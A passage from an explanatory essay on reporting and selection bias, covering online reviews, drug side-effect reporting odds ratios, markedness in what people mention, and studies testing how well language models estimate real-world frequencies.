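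The share of extreme ratings varies widely between review sites. Schoenmueller (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, examined over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and measured the share of ratings in the top and bottom fifths of each scale. If people used the whole scale evenly, this share would be 40%. It was higher on more than two-thirds of the platforms, including Amazon and Airbnb, but below 30% on RateBeer, MovieLens and Netflix. Extreme ratings were less common where the typical reviewer had written many reviews, possibly because people who review often also rate experiences they found unremarkable.

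Frequent and infrequent reviewers might give different ratings because they go to different places. Yelp's restaurant reviews allow a fairer comparison, because both groups rate the same restaurants. One-star and five-star ratings made up 57% of the infrequent reviewers' ratings and 36% of the frequent reviewers'. Schoenmueller also reports experiments in which some students reviewed the last restaurant they had visited or the last book they had read, while others reviewed one they had chosen to review before or would be most likely to review. The second group gave more extreme ratings. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between platforms, which also differ in what they sell and how they make money.

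Selection also affects how informative an average rating is. For 150 films released in 2017, critics' scores had a correlation of 0.79 with average ratings on IMDb, a film database, but only 0.37 with those on Amazon. IMDb's reviewers had written an average of 367 reviews each, compared with four for Amazon's. Who chose to write may not explain the whole gap, because film enthusiasts may also share critics' tastes.

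### Asking the silent customers

*Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2021) uses a hotel group's private satisfaction scores for 389,789 guests. Because the scores include guests who never posted a review, they make it possible to study the decision to write on its own. The group had asked about a quarter of the guests, chosen at random, to post a review. Among those it didn't ask, people who had privately rated their stay 4 out of 10 or lower made up 5% of guests but wrote 10% of the reviews. Guests who had given a 7 were the least likely to write.

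Karaman's fitted model gives a sense of how reluctant people are. It implies the following chances of posting a review.

| Private score | Not asked | Asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 10 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 out of 10 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

When hotels asked guests for reviews, the reviewers became much more like the guests as a whole. On a measure where 0 means that the two groups' private scores have identical distributions, the gap fell from 0.078 to 0.016. But the average rating did not become more accurate. In simulations for a typical hotel, the guests' true average was 4.41 out of 5, and the reviews averaged about 4.5 whether or not the hotel asked for them. Most guests were very satisfied, and very satisfied guests were still more likely to write a review when asked.

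Collider bias also creates a false correlation in this experiment. The group asked guests at random, so being asked was unrelated to the quality of the stay. But being asked and having a bad stay both affect who writes, and the table shows that their effects don't multiply. A guest who gave a 1 was about 6.5 times as likely to write as one who gave a 7 if nobody asked, but only 1.6 times as likely if the hotel asked. The selection factor is therefore about 0.25, so among reviewers, the odds of a terrible stay rather than a passable one would be about four times as high for guests the hotel hadn't asked. If a hotel started asking everyone, readers could conclude from its reviews that it had fixed its worst problems, even if the rooms hadn't changed.

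Guests who went to the website on their own saw the hotel's existing average and tended to move their public rating towards it. This distortion partly offset the bias in who chose to write. It pulled some of the extreme scores back towards the middle, which made the public ratings more representative.

Karaman also found that asking for reviews on the hotel group's own site reduced one-star reviews on TripAdvisor by 48%. That figure is doubtful because the early trial requested reviews for only one week, while the comparison covers 120 days of TripAdvisor reviews, and the estimate is only about two standard errors from zero. The main results are also limited, because all the guests belonged to a loyalty program and had answered a satisfaction survey that only about 2% of recipients answered.

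Paying for reviews brings in more lukewarm customers. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) analyzed an Airbnb experiment on 654,868 listings that had no reviews. If a guest hadn't written a review after eight or nine days, Airbnb sent either an ordinary reminder or an offer of a $25 coupon for writing one. The offer raised the share of guests who wrote from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41. If the coupon didn't change the ratings of guests who would have written anyway, the additional reviews averaged about 4.3 stars. On that assumption, the guests who wrote only for the coupon were still fairly satisfied on average, though slightly less than those who would have written without it.

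The coupon had no detectable effect on the number of nights sold or on revenue. Fradkin and Holtz note that most of these listings soon got other reviews anyway, and that Airbnb rounded average ratings to the nearest half star, which would hide a difference of 0.07. Even with the coupon, 63% of guests wrote no review, so the reviews may still be far from a complete record of guests' opinions.

*Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* (Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomized experiment in which people who chose to review their employer gave a different spread of ratings from people who had to. Relatively high payments reduced the difference, as did a message that appealed to the wish to help others. Glassdoor, an employer-review site, offers visitors fuller access if they contribute a review. In *Give to Get* (2017), its economist Chamberlain credits this policy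 with more moderate ratings, based on over 116,000 reviews. Glassdoor has an interest in that conclusion and did not assign the policy at random, so the experiment is better evidence.

### The reporting odds ratio

Drug regulators also collect voluntary reports. In the United States, patients, doctors and manufacturers can report a suspected side effect of a drug to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or of a vaccine to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). The law requires some reports, mainly from manufacturers, but whether a side effect is reported often depends on whether a patient or doctor suspects the drug and takes the trouble to report it.

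*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Side-effect databases also don't record how many people took a drug without trouble, so nobody can calculate the risk of a side effect from the reports alone.

Analysts therefore compare reports on one drug with reports on other drugs. The reporting odds ratio is the odds that a report on the drug concerns a particular event, divided by the same odds for reports on the other drugs. Suppose that 100 users of a drug suffer event E and 400 suffer other events, and that the numbers are the same in an equally large group taking comparable drugs. People report 5% of these events, except that a news story about the drug and E has led people to report 20% of the E cases among its users.

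| | Cases of E | Reports of E | Other events | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 100 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| Comparable drugs | 100 | 5 | 400 | 20 |

The reporting odds ratio is (20 × 20)/(20 × 5) = 4, although the drug has no connection with E. Analysts commonly flag a drug and an event as a possible signal if the ratio's whole 95% confidence interval is above 1. Here the interval runs from about 1.3 to 12.8, so the drug would be flagged.

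The false signal arises because publicity increased reporting of only one combination of drug and event. Low reporting alone would not create it, since the ratio would be 1 if people reported 5% of everything. The ratio would also be 1 if the news story had made people report every event with this drug four times as often, or E four times as often with every drug. Serious events are more likely to prompt a report than mild ones, but that alone doesn't distort the ratio either, for the same reason that outcome-dependent sampling preserves odds ratios.

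Even perfect reporting would leave another problem, because people enter the database only if something went wrong. Suppose the drug has no effect on E but halves the other events from 400 to 200. With 5% reporting throughout, the drug has 5 reports of E and 10 of other events, so the ratio rises to 2 and the drug looks dangerous because it prevents other illnesses. If the drug instead doubled every event, including E, the ratio would stay at 1 and the drug would look harmless.

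In 2007 the manufacturer of a thyroid hormone tablet used in New Zealand changed the tablet's inactive ingredients. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes how side-effect reports went from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months, amid heavy media coverage. *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported during a health scare* (Faasse and colleagues, 2012) found that reports rose particularly for the symptoms that television had mentioned. This is the pattern in the worked example, but some patients may actually have felt worse because they expected to, in which case publicity caused symptoms as well as reports.

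### One alarm that was right and one that probably wasn't

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea in infants, went on sale in the United States in 1998. By July 1999 VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described them that month in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. Twelve of the infants fell ill within a week of a dose. Chance alone would have produced about 14 to 16 such cases among all the vaccinated infants, so the count was worrying only because VAERS normally receives reports of only a fraction of cases.

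After the CDC recommended a pause, Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001) tested the link in *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine*. They found 429 infants with intussusception, whether or not anyone had suspected the vaccine, and compared their vaccination records with those of 1,763 other infants. The odds ratio for the period from 3 to 14 days after the first dose was about 22. By then the manufacturer had withdrawn the vaccine.

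*Suicidal Behavior and Depression in Smoking Cessation Treatments* (Moore, Furberg and colleagues, 2011) reported a reporting odds ratio of 8.4 for suicidal behavior or depression with varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, compared with nicotine replacement products. The FDA had issued public warnings about varenicline since 2007, which may have prompted more reports. Many people also buy nicotine patches without seeing a doctor, so there is often no prescriber to report a problem.

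*Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch* (Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. Among those with no history of psychiatric illness, 1.3% of the varenicline group had a moderate or severe psychiatric event, compared with 2.4% of the placebo group. Among those with such a history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%, a difference that chance could explain. The FDA removed its most prominent warning later that year. The trial doesn't rule out a small increase in suicide, which is too rare to study in 8,144 people, but its results are hard to reconcile with an odds ratio near 8.4.

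The FDA says that a side-effect report doesn't establish that a drug caused the event, and that reports can't show how often an event occurs. The official guidance on VAERS says that reports may be "incomplete, inaccurate, coincidental, or unverifiable", but that the system is useful because it can quickly reveal unexpected patterns across the country, which researchers can then investigate with better data.

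The RotaShield case supports that defense. The trials before approval included only about 10,000 vaccinated infants, too few to establish a risk later estimated at roughly one in 5,000 to 10,000, but fifteen reports were enough to start the right study within a year of launch. The varenicline case shows the harm of treating such reports as conclusive, since some smokers may have avoided an effective treatment for years because of the warning. A high reporting odds ratio is a poor estimate of a drug's effect, but it is a good reason to check who took the drug and what happened to them.

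### Complaint forums

A complaint forum doesn't even have the reports of other events that a side-effect database offers for comparison. Suppose an internet provider's customers post only if they have a slow connection or have dealt with rude staff.

Anyone on the forum with a good connection is then there because of rude staff, so customers seem to have one problem or the other, even if the two are unrelated. A reader, or a language model that summarized the posts accurately, could conclude that the provider's staff are polite mainly to people with slow connections. Posts from customers with neither problem would correct the mistake, but those customers have no reason to visit the forum.

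Ofcom, the British telecommunications regulator, publishes complaints per 100,000 customers, so a large provider doesn't look worse just because it is large. But this rate doesn't adjust for how readily each provider's customers complain. A provider that makes complaining difficult, or whose customers have given up on getting an answer, could have a low rate despite poor service. To compare the service itself, researchers would have to survey a random sample of each provider's customers, including those who never complained.

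## Why people mention the unusual, and what readers infer

A customer who posts a complaint still leaves out most of what happened. She writes that the engineer came two hours late, but not that he wore shoes. Selection therefore also happens within each text, as the writer decides which details to include. Part of this is markedness, the tendency to mention an attribute when it is unusual and omit it when it is expected.

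The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard explanation in 1975. His maxim of quantity is that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires, and no more. Readers already assume that engineers wear shoes, so there is no point in telling them. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) point out in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences* that Grice had doubts about the "no more" part, since extra information doesn't stop anyone from understanding a message.

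### Murder, breathing and plane crashes

Gordon and Van Durme compared how often various phrases appear in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| Phrase | Count | Compared with | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 |
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
| "my eyes" and similar | 18,455,030 | "my spleen" and similar | 47,216 |
| "won the race" | 66,011 | "lost the race" | 10,430 |
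| plane crash or accident | 603,933 | motorcycle crash or accident | 269,158 |

These counts are crude because they miss phrases like "took a breath" and include murders in novels. But everyone breathes thousands of times a day, so even better searches would not make the counts match how often these events happen.

According to official figures, the United States in 2006 had one motorcycle crash for every 122,209 miles traveled and one plane crash for every 80 million, so a crash was about 650 times as likely per mile on a motorcycle. There were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, which means plane crashes had about 2,700 times as many mentions per crash. That ratio is rough because the web text also covers other years and countries.

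Gordon and Van Durme offer five hypotheses about such gaps:

- The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of a sentence. They write about a man with one leg, not a man with two.
- The more people care about something, the more likely they are to report it, even if it is unsurprising. Reports of a forest fire cover the destroyed homes but rarely the dead chipmunks.
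- People leave out trivial facts even when they are unusual, such as a scratch on someone's left bicep.
- The gaps vary by genre. Sports pages overreport sports compared with crime.
- Some basic knowledge hardly ever appears in writing, for example that an object can't be in two places at once.

Writers may leave something out because nobody cares about it, as with the scratch, so readers can't assume that whatever goes unmentioned is normal.

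The counts can't separate surprise from importance as reasons for mentioning something, since murder is both rarer than breathing and more important to report. Hair color suggests that both matter. The web text has 594,997 references to brown hair and 382,989 to red hair. Writers often mention brown hair although it is common, presumably because readers want to know what people look like. But if brown-haired people outnumber redheads by, say, 20 to 1, writers are about 13 times as likely to mention a redhead's hair color as a brown-haired person's.

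### Black sheep

Suppose a district has 1,000 sheep, 950 white and 50 black. Writers refer to each sheep once, and they mention the color of 2% of the white sheep and 60% of the black ones. They therefore describe 19 sheep as white and 30 as black. Black accounts for 61% of the color mentions (30 of 49) but only 5% of the sheep, and a text predictor filling in the color would favor black.

A reader who knew how often writers mention each color could correct the error by dividing 19 by 2% to get 950 white sheep and 30 by 60% to get 50 black ones. She could also infer that a sheep whose color isn't mentioned is probably white, since 931 of those 951 sheep are, or 98%. In practice she would have to guess the two percentages, which would differ between a farmer's sales ledger and a children's story.

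Markedness can distort the relationship between two traits as well as the frequency of one, because what counts as unusual depends on the setting. Suppose a second district has 950 black sheep and 50 white ones, and writers there mention the color of 60% of the white sheep and 2% of the black. Black sheep then make up 39% of the mentions there, compared with 61% in the first district. A reader relying on the text would conclude that black sheep were more common in the first district, when they are 19 times as common in the second. District and color both affect whether a writer names the color, and their effects don't multiply. The selection factor is 900, which is large enough to reverse a very strong real correlation.

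### When speakers name a color

Experiments with colored objects can isolate the effect of surprise better than word counts can, because nothing important depends on the color. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (*Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, 2015) showed 43 Dutch students pictures of six objects and asked them to describe one so that a partner could identify it. The object was always the only one of its kind, so "the tomato" would have been enough. Other people had rated how typical each color was of its object, from blue peppers and red lettuce at one end to red tomatoes at the other. The less typical the color, the more often speakers named it. In a second experiment, the effect was weaker for objects with complex, distinctive shapes, which people can recognize without color.

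Similarly, *When redundancy is useful* (2019) reports that speakers are less likely to name an object's color the more typical the object is. Its examples include yellow, brown and blue bananas.

Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?*, argues that even an unnecessary color word can help a listener find an object. The only cup on a crowded table is easier to spot if you know it is blue. Consistent with this, speakers used more unnecessary color words when the objects differed in color than when they were all the same color. They also used more in English than in Spanish, where the adjective follows the noun, so the listener may have found the object before hearing its color. And they named the colors of clothes more often than those of geometrical figures, perhaps because color matters more in clothes. How often people mention a feature therefore doesn't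 depend only on how unusual it is.

### What parents tell children

Parents tend to mention what is unusual about things, even to young children who don't yet know what is normal. Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky (2020), in *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*, studied recordings of 64 Chicago-area families, made at home every four months while the children were between 14 and 58 months old. They took 1,901 pairs of adjectives and nouns from the parents' speech, such as "red onion", and asked people how often the adjective was true of the thing, from "never" to "always". The average answer was below "about half the time" at every age studied. Parents described typical features somewhat more often to the youngest children than to older ones.

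In *Remarkable Features*, Bergey (2023) extended the analysis to 4,779 pairs and found much the same pattern in everyday conversations between British adults. Children's own speech followed it too, though they may partly have been copying their parents.

These ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Shirts come in so many colors that no single color describes half of them, so a parent who named shirt colors at random would also score below the midpoint. To show that parents leave out typical features, researchers would need to know which objects were in the room and which features the parents didn't mention. In the Dutch experiment, researchers controlled for this by choosing the objects. Speakers may also adjust to children more than the recordings suggest, since *Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See?* found that they use more unnecessary color words with children than with adults.

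The bias hardly matters for carrots, because a child who hears about a purple carrot has already seen plenty of orange ones. Bergey and colleagues are more concerned about things children learn about mainly through language, such as unfamiliar social groups.

### What listeners infer

If listeners know that people mention the unusual, they can allow for it. In Bergey's experiments, adults saw made-up objects and heard someone ask for one, either as "the toma" or as "the blue toma". They then judged how common blue was among tomas in general. Those who had heard "blue" gave lower estimates, even when the speaker had needed the word to tell two tomas apart. Someone who only counted how often "blue" and "toma" occurred together would have drawn the opposite conclusion. About half of the five- and six-year-olds tested struggled with the answer scale. The rest tended to answer as the adults did,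 a result Bergey treats as preliminary.

A speaker who states the obvious can also mislead listeners. In one of Kravtchenko and Demberg's 24 stories, John comes home with groceries, and his roommate Susan tells another roommate that he has been to the store and paid the cashier. Readers rated how often John usually pays, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), and other readers did the same without seeing Susan's remark. The researchers ran three versions with 700 people each, and these are the averages across the stories.

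| Form of the remark | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 |

Some readers evidently reasoned that Susan wouldn't have mentioned the payment unless John often failed to pay. The exclamation mark alone can't explain the result, because "He got some apples!" did not lower the ratings for buying apples. The remark about the cashier also made little difference when readers had already been told that John was broke and usually didn't pay. Most written sentences end with a period, so the five-point drop is probably the best guide to ordinary text.

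Readers differed sharply in ways the averages don't show. Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, repeated the version with the exclamation mark and asked 193 people to explain their ratings. In 46% of the explanations, people said or implied that the habit was unusual for the character, and the ratings they were explaining averaged 52. In 39% they saw nothing odd, and the ratings averaged 94. In another 6% they considered the inference but rejected it. Eighty people drew the inference in most of their stories, 51 mostly didn't, and the other 62 were inconsistent. People who scored higher on reasoning tests were more likely to draw it. People explained their ratings only after giving them, so the explanations may not match what they were thinking at the time.

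This makes it hard to correct the record by adding the missing facts one at a time. A writer who noticed that texts rarely say that a sheep is white could start describing every white sheep as white, and a reader who counts mentions of color would get a better estimate. But a reader who looks for the point of each remark might wonder what color the other sheep were.

### How the norm shows through

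Writers who don't state what is normal often give it away. Gordon and Van Durme describe several kinds of sentence that do this.

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Both my legs hurt" is a complaint about pain, but it makes sense only if the writer has exactly two legs. "I forgot the money to buy groceries" takes for granted that people pay for food. The writer isn't trying to report either fact, so neither gets left out for being uninteresting.

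Sentences about unmet expectations can reveal what people expect, even when the event they report is an exception. Suppose a reader collects sentences like "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break". If she only counts outcomes, she will conclude that dropped glasses survive, whereas she can infer from the word "but" that people expect them to break. Similarly, "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that people normally sleep at least once a day.

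A denial can work the same way. Nobody would bother to write that a tree had no branches unless trees usually had them. The inference is weaker for a positive description such as "a blue pencil", which suggests only that not all pencils are blue, so a reader couldn't learn from it that many are yellow.

All these clues show which outcome the writer expected, but not how strongly. "But it didn't break" would make sense whether 60% or 95% of dropped glasses break. The clues also reflect what the writer believes is normal, which may be wrong. If most people wrongly think that lottery winners end up miserable, a newspaper may report that a winner is rich "but happy", and a reader would pick up the false belief. Some indirect references are also still biased, since writers refer to a plane that crashed much more often than to a plane that landed.

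### Labels for people

Writers use phrases such as "female surgeon" and "male nurse" when they think readers would otherwise assume the opposite sex. Bergey gives the example of a colleague who says "We should hire a female professor". A listener might infer that the department has few women.

There is less evidence about when writers use such labels than about when people mention colors. The experiments on speakers used objects such as fruit, vegetables and cups, and the studies of family conversations kept only the most concrete adjectives and nouns. These studies make it plausible that writers mention a surgeon's sex more often when she is a woman, but they don't measure how much more often. Researchers could measure this by taking a list of surgeons whose sex is known and checking how news articles describe each one.

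Gordon and Van Durme discuss a similar habit with nationality. People who call someone a Canadian citizen are unlikely to add that he was born in Canada, but may well call him "an Egyptian-born Canadian" if he was born in Egypt. A program that learned only from stated birthplaces would therefore overestimate the share of Canadians born abroad.

Labels can mislead readers in opposite ways. If writers often say "female surgeon" and almost never "male surgeon", a reader who counts the labels will think that most surgeons are women. Someone who assumes writers label what is unusual will instead think that very few are, which will be wrong if writers keep using the label out of habit long after women have become common in surgery.

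A label can also create a false correlation with something else in the story. Suppose newspapers run 200 stories about female surgeons and 800 about male surgeons, and 10% of each group concern a surgical error. Reporters write "female surgeon" in 30% of the error stories about women and 10% of the other stories about women. They write just "surgeon" everywhere else.

| | Stories about errors | Other stories | Share about errors |
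|---|---|---|---|
| "Female surgeon" | 6 | 18 | 25% |
| "Surgeon" | 94 | 882 | 10% |

A reader who assumes that a "surgeon" is a man unless told otherwise would think that women make far more errors than men, even if every story is true and newspapers cover errors by men and women equally. The false correlation arises because the reader recognizes only the women whom reporters label as women, and reporters are more likely to add the label when the surgeon has made an error.

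People also draw conclusions about groups that nobody mentions. Child and Family Blog's *How children learn common stereotypes from what adults say and don't* describes an experiment in which children learned about two invented groups, zarpies and gorps. When a narrator from the same town said that zarpies were good at baking pizzas, children inferred that gorps were bad at it. They didn't infer this when the narrator was a first-time visitor, presumably because a visitor might not know how well gorps bake.

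## Language models tested against known frequencies

People tend to mention unusual things. Human readers can allow for this because they have seen ordinary things, such as white sheep, for themselves, but a text predictor has only the text. Its answers may match how often things happen or how often people write about them, depending on the model and how researchers phrase the question.

### Early models on breathing, murder and bananas

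Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of murder and breathing with three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They gave the models sentences such as "The person is ___" and treated the score for each verb as an estimate of how often the event happens. Over a lifetime, an American breathes about 660 million times and has roughly a 1 in 229 chance of being murdered. Yet in the web text they used for comparison, being murdered or killed came up 8.5 times as often as breathing. The same ratio in the models' scores was 2.5 for BERT, 4.6 for GPT-2 and 9.7 for RoBERTa.

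Across 20 actions, all three models were further from the real frequencies than the word counts were. Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models did better than the counts on some common actions that people rarely mention, but exaggerated very rare ones. It is unclear which common actions these were. Their main text says the models did worse on thinking and breathing, but their appendix shows BERT closer to the real frequencies than the counts were on both.

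These scores may also be a poor measure of what a model has learned about the world. A model trained to predict text should give "killed" a high score after "The person is", because writers often continue the sentence that way.

Shwartz and Choi also tested the idea that sentences about unmet expectations reveal what is normal. They had five models choose the likelier of two causes or effects, with and without sentences such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite". Adding these sentences made four of the five models less accurate. The models gave too little weight to the word "not", so they favored any sentence whose topics were related, such as onions and watering eyes.

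Colors allow a cleaner test, because researchers can ask people what color things usually are. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, collected color ratings for 521 objects. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Language models' color predictions correlated on average at about 0.4 with people's ratings and 0.63 with the counts in books. For objects with one typical color, the best model named that color 43% of the time, about as often as picking the color that books mention most would (44%).

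A year later, much larger models did far better. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 and PaLM on the same objects after showing them five solved examples. Both named the typical color of single-colored objects more than 80% of the time. Larger versions of PaLM made predictions that were closer to people's ratings and slightly further from the counts in books.

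The large models may have learned from sentences that the counts miss. The counts covered only colors directly before an object's name, as in "green banana", whereas the prompt began "It is known that most bananas have the color", a statement that might appear in a book for small children. Without the solved examples, PaLM's score on these objects fell from 81% to 53%, perhaps because the examples made clear that the question was about the normal color of bananas and not the color of a particular banana in a story.

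*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models no longer reliably gave possible events a higher probability than impossible ones when the possible events were unusual and the topic of the sentence gave no clue. Earlier successes may therefore have depended on how familiar the events sounded rather than on whether they were possible.

### Stating a frequency and producing one

A language model can do well when tested on the frequencies it states but badly when tested on the frequencies in the text it generates, or the reverse. If someone asks a model what share of American deaths comes from heart disease, it may answer 29% because that figure was in its training text. If the same person then asks for a hundred stories about someone who died, the model might write about murder in half of them.

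In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared models' estimates with ten American datasets on subjects such as health, drug use, jobs and arrests. They asked some questions about an individual, such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", and took the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its estimate of the population shares. They also asked for the probability directly, in steps of five percentage points. A score of 0 meant the model did no better than guessing that all answers were equally common, and 100 meant its figures were statistically indistinguishable from the data.

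| | Shares inferred from answers about a person | Shares the model stated |
|---|---|---|
| One characteristic, such as age | 22 | 41 |
| Two to five characteristics | 17 | 33 |

These are average scores for the best models. The lower scores in the first column don't necessarily reflect ignorance. If 20% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana, "no" is the best answer about any one of them, and a model that always answers "no" will appear to estimate the rate at 0%. The stated probabilities avoid this problem but were still poor.

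The results for relationships between traits are worse than the table suggests. Someone who knew only the average for the whole population and gave it for every group would have scored 46 on the harder questions. Plečko and colleagues say that all the models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, would score close to zero measured against this standard. Letting GPT-4.1 search the web didn't help on 11 tasks where it had scored zero. The models could estimate to some extent how common things are overall, but showed little ability to estimate how this varies with people's other characteristics.

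The models did comparatively well on arrests, jobs and college degrees. The agencies publish these figures as ready-made tables, so the models may have memorized them. Plečko and colleagues tested for memorization by checking whether models did better on questions whose wording they could predict better, and found no relation. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because a model could have been trained on the table without being trained on the question. A good score on arrests also doesn't show that a model can accurately estimate who commits crimes, since arrests depend on whom the police look for and catch.

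Researchers can make memorization less helpful by asking about unusual combinations of traits. *OpenEstimate* (2025) asks models for statistics about subgroups and compares their errors with those of an estimate based on five real cases. This is a sensible standard because a model that can't beat that estimate adds little to a very small survey.

There is less direct evidence about how models estimate the frequency of dramatic events. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a group of tests on salience, and some of its prompts include a warning that vivid events can seem more common than they are. But the tests measure whether the order of two options affects which one a model chooses. Researchers could test frequency estimates directly by asking models how common each of the 41 causes of death used by Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) is, and could separately count the causes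 of death in stories the models write.

### When a model simulates a population

Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, measured generated frequencies in this way. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, filled in a depression questionnaire for 28,800 imaginary people of specified race, gender, income and relationship status. Keough instructed the models to base the answers on how likely the symptoms were in each group. The questionnaire is scored from 0 to 24.

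The imaginary people were believable individually. Of those with high scores, 97.3% had low mood or loss of interest, at least one of which is necessary for a formal diagnosis of depression. But as a group they were much too depressed, with about 18% scoring high enough for treatment, compared with 7.5% of American adults. That comparison probably exaggerates the error, because half of the imaginary people were transgender, compared with under 1% of adults. When Keough left out the transgender cases, though, every group he could check still scored between 2.8 and 5.5 points too high. White adults, for example, averaged about 7.2 in the simulations and 2.9 in the survey data. Using more recent survey data reduced the gaps by about a point but closed none of them.

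The models also got differences between groups wrong. Black and Hispanic adults score slightly higher than white adults in the survey. Two of the models understated both differences, and the other two removed or reversed them.

A recording rule could explain part of the excess. People who write about their answers to a depression questionnaire have often sought help, so the training text may contain few questionnaires from people who feel fine. Keough's results loosely fit this explanation, since the imaginary people were more depressed than the general population but less so than a group of patients entering treatment. However, one version of the prompt looked like a clinic's intake form, which could have led the models to give answers typical of patients. The form can't be the whole explanation, because the scores were also too high when the prompt was a person's description of themselves.

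A model can generate the wrong frequencies even if it has the right ones. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that models asked for descriptions in which heights had a standard deviation of 10 cm produced standard deviations of about 1 to 6 cm. When asked to make all coat colors equally common, Llama-3.3 made 96% of the coats green, which is unlikely to reflect how common green coats were in its training text.

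In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), models were good at judging which of several biased coins had produced a series of flips, but their own flips didn't match the bias they had been told to use. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), which tested models including Gemini-3.0-Pro, reports that larger models don't solve the problem. Reordering the options in the prompt also changed which ones a model favored.

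Reading a language model's word probabilities directly is no more reliable. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) tested this on 80 networks of related variables whose probabilities were known. Estimates obtained this way were worse than random numbers, but one method of asking the model for the probabilities did better.

A model that writes too many murder stories has not necessarily learned a false frequency from the record. Researchers also need to ask the same model for the actual share of murders. If its answer is right, the error arises when it generates text, or it has correctly learned what stories are like. If its answer and its stories are both wrong in the direction of the training text, the record is a more likely source.

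Post-training could in principle correct or worsen the errors a model learned from the record. Plečko and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, a common form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Some improved and others got worse, with no substantial change overall. Keough tested only finished assistants, so his results can't show at which stage the errors arose. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a model can do much better on typical colors without any post-training, if the prompt makes the question clear.

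### What people leave out of captions

People hardly write about some things at all. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from pictures with captions. Someone who posts a photo might write "at the game today!" but is unlikely to count the people in it or say who is standing to the left of whom. They have even less reason to mention things the photo doesn't show, or that the ball in the air will come down.

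Kamath and colleagues searched captions for words that express position, count, negation and order in time, then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described the picture in that way. In LAION, a collection of two billion web captions, they estimated that 1.7% of captions described counts, 0.2% order in time, and 0.1% each position and negation, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

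They then tested models on choosing the right caption or count for a picture. In the negation test, for example, a model had to pick the one thing an object was not. Some of the percentages of correct answers follow.

| | Positions | Counts | Negation | Time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 11 | 25 | 50 |
| OpenCLIP (ViT-H/14) | 26 | 60 | 13 | 59 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 88 | 84 | 41 | 81 |
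| OpenAI's o1 | 98 | 88 | 65 | 97 |
| People (estimate) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION, did worse than chance on negation because it tended to ignore the word "not" and choose something that was true of the object. It did better on counts, which is consistent with the larger share of captions that mention them, but the counting test pictures originally came from LAION, so they may have been in its training data. On average, the models with openly available training data scored 54 points lower than people.

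To test whether size would help, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP that differed in model size, number of captions and length of training. Bigger versions recognized objects much more accurately, but were no better at positions or time order. They improved very slightly on negation, with error rates still around 87%. They also improved at counting, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation. We would expect these results if most of the additional captions left out the same things, just as more biographies collected under the same recording rule would preserve a false correlation.

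The paper's title is broader than this experiment supports. All 32 models learn by matching whole pictures with captions, and other researchers blame that training method for some of the same failures. The o1 model, from 2024, already came close to people on positions and time order. Its training data are secret, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it improved through size, a different method or captions written for the purpose. The result is most convincing as a warning against collecting more ordinary captions for models like OpenCLIP.

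Asking people to write down what they usually omit works well. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 pictures under different instructions and counted the captions that included each kind of information.

| Instructions | Positions | Counts | Negation | Time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (from COCO, a standard collection) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Asked for positions and counts (from PixMo) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
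| Asked for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

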